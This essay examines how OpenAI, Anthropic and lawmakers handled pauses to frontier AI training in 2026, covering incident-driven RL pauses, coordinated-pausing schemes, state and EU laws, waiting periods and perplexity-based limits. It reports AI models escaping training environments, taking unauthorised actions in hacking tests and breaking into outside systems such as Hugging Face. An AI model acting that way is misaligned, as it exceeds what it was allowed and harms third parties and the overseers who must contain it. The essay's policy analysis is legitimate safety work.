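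Judging by the spring effort, "at least six weeks" may be optimistic, though the new effort can build on the earlier improvements. The spring effort began in early April, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Most teams had done so by early summer, after two months or more. Amodei's announcement says the delay is meant to improve the protection of the model's weights and the model's alignment, but it doesn't specify a test that Anthropic must pass before starting the training run. The run had still not begun in early December.

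### How the triggers and the delays compare

| Decision | What set it off | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL pause | Break-in at Hugging Face | RL on models intended for release, and the largest planned RL run | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI's Astra slowdown | Capability evaluations and expert judgment | Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August, with release on 3 September |
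| Anthropic's RL pause | Unauthorised actions during hacking tests | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some |
| OpenAI's September halt | Escape from a training environment | Training of the most capable models | About four weeks at most from the announcement |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No incident, according to Amodei | Start of the next model's pretraining | At least six weeks |

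Astra comes closest to being an example of a capability evaluation changing a model's development, but the effect of the tests is hard to separate from the effect of the break-in. In the week of the finding, before OpenAI announced it, Michael Dalton of OpenAI told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. A spokesperson later attributed Astra's delay first to the pause after Hugging Face and then to extra time spent making the launch safe. Yet on 18 August the company had told Fortune (2026) that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

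These statements are compatible if OpenAI was already planning better security, the break-in made it urgent, and OpenAI then used the Astra result to decide which work needed the strictest controls. On this reading, the evaluation's clearest effects were that OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet those controls and monitored every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and respect restrictions, but it had other reasons to do this after the break-in.

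The delays were short compared with the pace of progress. If METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 9% in two weeks, 19% in four and 30% in six. A developer that stopped completely would fall behind by about that much. These companies probably lost less because their pauses were partial and their researchers continued other work. However, a delay to pretraining may delay every later stage of that model.

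Even so, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given how close the leading American companies are to one another. Pausing RL for two weeks is a much smaller sacrifice, especially if the company can use the same chips for something else.

### Caught in time, or too late?

The Next Web asked this question about Astra in August, given that OpenAI's agents had already escaped from several test environments. The case for answering "in time" is that the company found Astra's ability before releasing it, announced its suspicion within a day, and spent nearly four weeks testing the model and strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI has reported no harmful incident involving Astra during that period.

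But the result came too late to inform the decision to start training Astra, because the model already existed. It was on sale four weeks later. An early warning could have come only from tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, or of an early Astra checkpoint. OpenAI said it based its August conclusion on tests over "the past few days", which suggests that the size of the improvement surprised the company.

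The same result did arrive in time for Astra's successors, because OpenAI was still holding back its largest RL run and could set new security requirements before letting it go ahead. A warning that comes too late for one model can still inform decisions about the next if the developer hasn't started training it.

OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face too late, a week after it happened. It later tested the safeguards it had been using for released models and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. The company had deliberately switched them off for the evaluation, without putting strong enough protection around the test.

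Anthropic was slower still, since it didn't find its January break-in until August, after seven more months of training and testing. The February rollback shows that it could respond within days when its staff were watching a training run closely, but they weren't watching the outside evaluations.

OpenAI's September escape is the strongest evidence that the system had not worked. It happened 23 days after the large run restarted under requirements meant to keep models contained. Either those requirements didn't cover the environment that failed, or they weren't good enough. Although the escape involved only limited access, OpenAI halted its most capable training runs within a week, which was better than waiting for another break-in. But its August work had left weaknesses that a longer pause with more thorough attacks might have found.

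Anthropic's November delay is the only one of the pauses that can't have been a late response to a known incident. Whether it came early enough depends on the state of Anthropic's security and alignment in January, and on whether the company is willing to wait longer if six weeks isn't enough.

### What outsiders cannot check

A company can present an ordinary gap in its schedule as a pause for safety. On StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have used its chips for post-training anyway. The public evidence can't rule this out, because outsiders who see a run begin in January can't tell whether Anthropic was ready to start it in November.

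The staff transfers make that explanation only slightly less likely. Pretraining researchers might have less to do between runs, so lending them to safety projects would disrupt little. Moving RL and inference staff would be more disruptive, because they would be busy during post-training. Anthropic's total of more than 100 isn't broken down by team.

Another commenter, Jacob Young, expected an employee to speak out if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. That possibility gives some protection against an outright lie, but less against a decision with mixed motives, because few employees know both the training schedule and why executives changed it.

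Anthropic's stock-market listing makes the motives harder to judge. The company raised $81 billion and began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement. The money makes a delay easier to afford, and a reputation for caution may appeal to some customers, but new shareholders may want faster growth. Amodei wrote that the company had made the decision "recently", which could mean before or after the listing.

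OpenAI's delays are no easier to measure. It had set no public launch date for Astra before the slowdown, so the release on 3 September can't be compared with a published schedule. The spokesperson who described Astra as late said only that the delay was "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI might have spent some of that time on ordinary testing or finding enough computing power for customers.

Outsiders also cannot tell how much work stopped. "Certain frontier training" and "higher-risk" environments could mean most of a company's reinforcement learning or a small part of it. To measure the cost, outsiders would need to know how much computing power each paused run had been using and what those chips did in the meantime. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research but gave no total.

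The companies also decided for themselves when their safeguards were good enough to resume. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined how OpenAI's models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident, but their investigation of the break-in was not an approval to resume training. Anthropic could now do better because it has outside evaluators with access like that of employees. Before January, it could show them the original schedule and write down what its security and alignment work must achieve before pretraining begins. The evaluators could then report whether the company met that standard before starting.

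## Competitors, agreements and laws

When a developer stops training to deal with a danger, its competitors can carry on. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, giving this as its main reason. If the most careful company stops, a less careful one takes the lead, and the world gets a similar model with weaker safeguards.

That conclusion follows only if rivals are close enough to overtake the company during its pause, less careful than it is, and likely to continue regardless of what it does.

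### Does a lone pause hand over the lead?

Rivals were close in 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to twelve months. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking.

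With gaps like these, a company would lose its lead in an open-ended pause but might keep it in a short one. A company three months ahead could stop for six weeks and still be ahead. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A partial pause sets a company back even less. Anthropic kept smaller-scale research going while it delayed pretraining, and Amodei expected this to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

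It is harder to show that the rivals are less careful. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both broke into outside systems, and METR did not think Anthropic's safety evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. Every company can believe it is more careful than its rivals, but they can't all be right. The case for worrying about developers further behind is stronger. Stelling and colleagues graded some companies' written policies far lower than others, and none of the twelve companies they graded was a commercial Chinese developer. Still, a company's written policy is weak evidence of how carefully its staff work.

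Evidence is mixed on whether rivals ignore each other's warnings. Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and then paused some reinforcement learning (RL). Parekh reports that when Amodei called for slower progress in September, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

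But agreeing in public is easy, and progress didn't visibly slow. Rivals seem to have copied each other's precautions more readily than they slowed down. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes data Anthropic published on three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

### When slowing down is the better reply

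People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing personally, argues that the incentives may be less bad than that. In Carlsmith's example, two countries could build superintelligence, and the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

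To compare the options, suppose you value a surviving world at 100 if you lead it, 80 if it is shared, and 60 if your rival leads it, and you value extinction at 0. These values are invented. If you both rush, you each have an even chance of finishing first. The table shows your expected value.

| | Rival rushes | Rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 37 | 50 |
| You go slowly | 24 | 72 |

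A government should match its rival's pace. If the rival goes slowly, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both sides can settle on going slowly without being forced to, but only if each believes the other will. A government that assumes its rival will race can therefore cause a race.

The result depends on the values. If you valued the shared world at less than about 56, rushing would be better whatever your rival did. A rival that doesn't believe in the danger would also rush regardless, as Carlsmith acknowledges. Company executives may also give less weight to extinction and more to revenue than this example does.

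### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a way for developers to stop together. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
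4. Researchers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme removes much of the advantage that rivals would gain from one company's pause. It also gives them a warning about abilities their own next models may soon have. The drawback is that every participant learns the ability is achievable, and a company that secretly kept training could use the pause to catch up.

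Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ in what makes developers stop.

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Anyone can refuse |
| Agreement between developers | They have promised each other to stop under set conditions | Competitors agree to limit their own output |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests everyone's models, and all have agreed to pause if any model fails | Same legal problem, and everyone relies on one auditor's tests |
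| Legal requirement | The law requires testing and pausing | Legislators have to pass it, and it stops at the border |

Antitrust law was the main legal obstacle they identified. It generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, since customers then pay more or wait longer. A joint pause delays new products, so a court might treat it as such an agreement even if the companies' motive was safety. A legal requirement to pause would largely avoid the problem because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other.

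In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a voluntary slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The suit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to discourage talk of pausing, though it doesn't show that the companies broke the law.

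Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could say, for example, that companies may share a dangerous test result but must decide separately whether to stop.

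The events of July and August resembled the scheme, although there was no agreement. OpenAI disclosed a failure, Anthropic looked for the same problem, and both paused some training while they fixed it. But the warning came from a break-in rather than a capability test. The scheme's last step was also missing, because each company decided by itself when to resume.

On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is much weaker than a promise to stop when a rival's model fails a test.

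### What the law already requires

Laws in Europe and three American states now cover frontier developers. These laws mostly require companies to assess risks and publish what they do about them. None clearly gives an official the power to halt a training run.

| Rules | In effect | Duties that bear on training | What authorities can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Assess risk throughout development, and continue only if the developer finds it acceptable | Fine the developer, or restrict or recall a model on the market |
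| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report on risks from internal use | Fine the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Fine the developer, up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Enforce those duties |

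The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) contains the strongest commitment about training. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign agree to run lighter tests at chosen points during development, such as after using a set amount of computing power, and to continue only if they judge the risk acceptable. However, each developer writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Act also applies to models that reach the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

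California's SB 53 could make a company's promise to pause legally binding, because large developers have to follow the frameworks they publish. But it doesn't require them to promise a pause, and it may discourage them from making one, since the promise would create an obligation they could violate. A company can also choose what to put in the document it files. OpenAI's requirement to halt development at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework, while its California compliance document mostly covers models it has released.

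State laws may also miss some of the most capable models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, used less than that in a single training run, often far less. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so some of these models may still qualify. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and officials can also designate models below that threshold.

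### Pending bills and licences for training

Congress was considering stronger measures in early December, none of which had become law. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they would affect training:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised version.
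- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, by which time training is over.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

A limit on the growth of capabilities would affect training most directly, because a developer would have to plan the size and timing of its next model to stay within the limit. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time.

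Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed going much further. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Judging by the article's title, the list might cover models already in use. A ban avoids arguments about whether a company's safeguards are good enough, but a great deal depends on how it defines a forbidden system.

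Licensing is an older idea, between fines and a ban. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke licences. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing the same year. To get a licence for a training run, a developer might submit its forecast, its last model's test results and its security plan. The regulator could approve the run up to a set amount of effective compute, require tests at set checkpoints, and suspend the licence if a result was worse than forecast.

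Licensing would stop domestic rivals from continuing to train models during a pause, because they would need licences too. It would also make someone outside the company responsible for the decision. But the regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, using forecasts that have often been wrong. If it granted licences too easily, a dangerous run would gain official approval. Only the largest companies could afford to apply if the process required a lot of paperwork.

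California nearly regulated the start of training in 2024. Its bill SB 1047 would have barred developers from training the largest models until they had a safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models by size and cost, which might have given the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. McCandlish's disclosure suggests this worry was reasonable, though a lower threshold or a test of capability would have addressed it better than having no rule.

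### Amodei's principles

In June 2026 Amodei proposed letting the government block the *deployment* of models that failed outside tests, as described in The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). By November he wanted that power to cover training as well. Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
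2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
5. No company trains or deploys a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security have improved to match.

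The requirement to assess risk at the start of training is close to what Shevlane and colleagues recommended in 2023, but it would be compulsory. The power to block training would come with a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. States could still pass stricter laws. Amodei argues that "any federal bill should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

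Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws but objects to the strategy behind his essay. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that other developers will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's lead also encourages them to race, which is a bad trade if even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate".

#### The waiting period

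Amodei's most original proposal is the waiting period. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, its staff won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. They can still use it for safety and security work.

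A simple calculation shows how much a wait slows a company down. Suppose a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, and the company has to wait *w* days before using it. During the wait, research continues at the old speed. Once the wait is over, making up the lost progress takes

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets research back 7 days and a 90-day wait sets it back 45. If the model adds only 20%, the setbacks are about 2 days and 15 days. The rule therefore slows research little while AI contributes little to it, and slows it more as self-improvement speeds up, which is when a delay is most useful.

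A waiting period would also give evaluators time to work. A METR evaluation could just be finished within Anthropic's 14 days, but an eight-week laboratory trial would need the longer wait proposed as a legal requirement. Under either wait, some results could arrive before the model began to influence how its successor was built.

The rule needs careful definitions, though. A company could release a series of small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. It could use a checkpoint for research before training officially ended. And some safety work, such as finding out why a model fails at long tasks, can also make models more capable.

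### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Passing each successive limit would require evidence of adequate safeguards. In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism would be fair if companies never agreed on numbers, but OpenAI's chief scientist had already suggested a way to measure the limits.

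Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities p₁ to p_N, its loss, or log-perplexity, is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the log-perplexity, so a lower value of either means better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that model gave the correct token a typical probability of 47%, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5.

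Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Developers would agree on a limit and stay above it until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One possible milestone is developing a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

For training decisions, the measure has a major advantage over most dangerous-capability tests because staff can forecast loss well before a run and follow it throughout pretraining. They could stop at the limit instead of waiting ten days for test results. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also preferred the measure to a limit on computing power, because it accounts for better algorithms.

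#### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss figures and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss useful for research but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss does not measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's internal index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

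Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies to do more RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. This objection deserves particular weight because Anthropic has evidence that flawed RL tasks contributed to its own incidents.

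A limit on loss per token would also affect companies differently depending on how they split text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 760 on the same passage. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.58. With a limit of 0.70, only the second company would have to stop. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, provided everyone used the same text and kept it out of the training data.

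These objections don't make perplexity useless. Pachocki wanted to combine it with other measurements, and Kaplan suggests three: the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. But measuring the last two brings back the testing difficulties that a single number was supposed to avoid. Developers would also still need dangerous-capability evaluations, because perplexity is a poor predictor of particular abilities such as hacking.

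### Why the AI Futures Project wants more

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they fall far short. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long each measure would delay two milestones, using the group's model of AI progress.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
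|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, adopted throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait is generous, since it assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland considers that figure slightly too low. Such a small effect weakens both the argument that the delay makes the world much safer and the argument that a company would lose too much by delaying.

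Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic law could not provide enough time and the two countries would need an agreement.

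The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. In the meantime, it would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than require a safety case for each training run. Enforcing a cap requires inspectors to count chips and check how they are being used, which is difficult but involves less judgment than deciding whether a safety argument is convincing.

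Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed such an agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research while keeping today's safe applications available. Verification is central to the plan because neither side trusts the other. Going by McCandlish's figures, verification would get harder as algorithms improved, because inspectors would have to find smaller training runs.

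AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting with domestic rules before any international agreement. These rules could establish inspection methods that other countries might later accept. According to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 AI workers called for the United States to help pace development, in a letter that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed.

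### The case against slowing down

Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because delay would postpone its benefits. For example, if AI would bring forward a cure for a disease by a year, a year's delay would mean another year of deaths from that disease. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman has backed independent auditors and shared standards, but has said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation.

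Carlsmith, who favours the ability to slow AI development, worries most about who would control a slowdown. An international agreement might concentrate development in a few government-approved projects, and whoever ran them could gain enormous power. A badly designed slowdown could also provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer.

Another objection is that capabilities could jump when a pause ends. If chip production and research continue during the pause, a developer could then use several years' worth of new chips and ideas at once, perhaps passing several alert thresholds in a single training run. The objection is weaker if the rules cap research computing as well as large training runs, because the cap would slow the flow of new ideas.

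These costs have to be compared with the harm that a delay would prevent. Amodei used to doubt that a pause was worthwhile, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models show such behaviour, so researchers could now use the extra time to study it. A delay is therefore more valuable than it was in 2023, but only if developers spend it on that work. Anthropic moved staff to safety during its pretraining delay, but none of the state laws requires a company that pauses to do the same.
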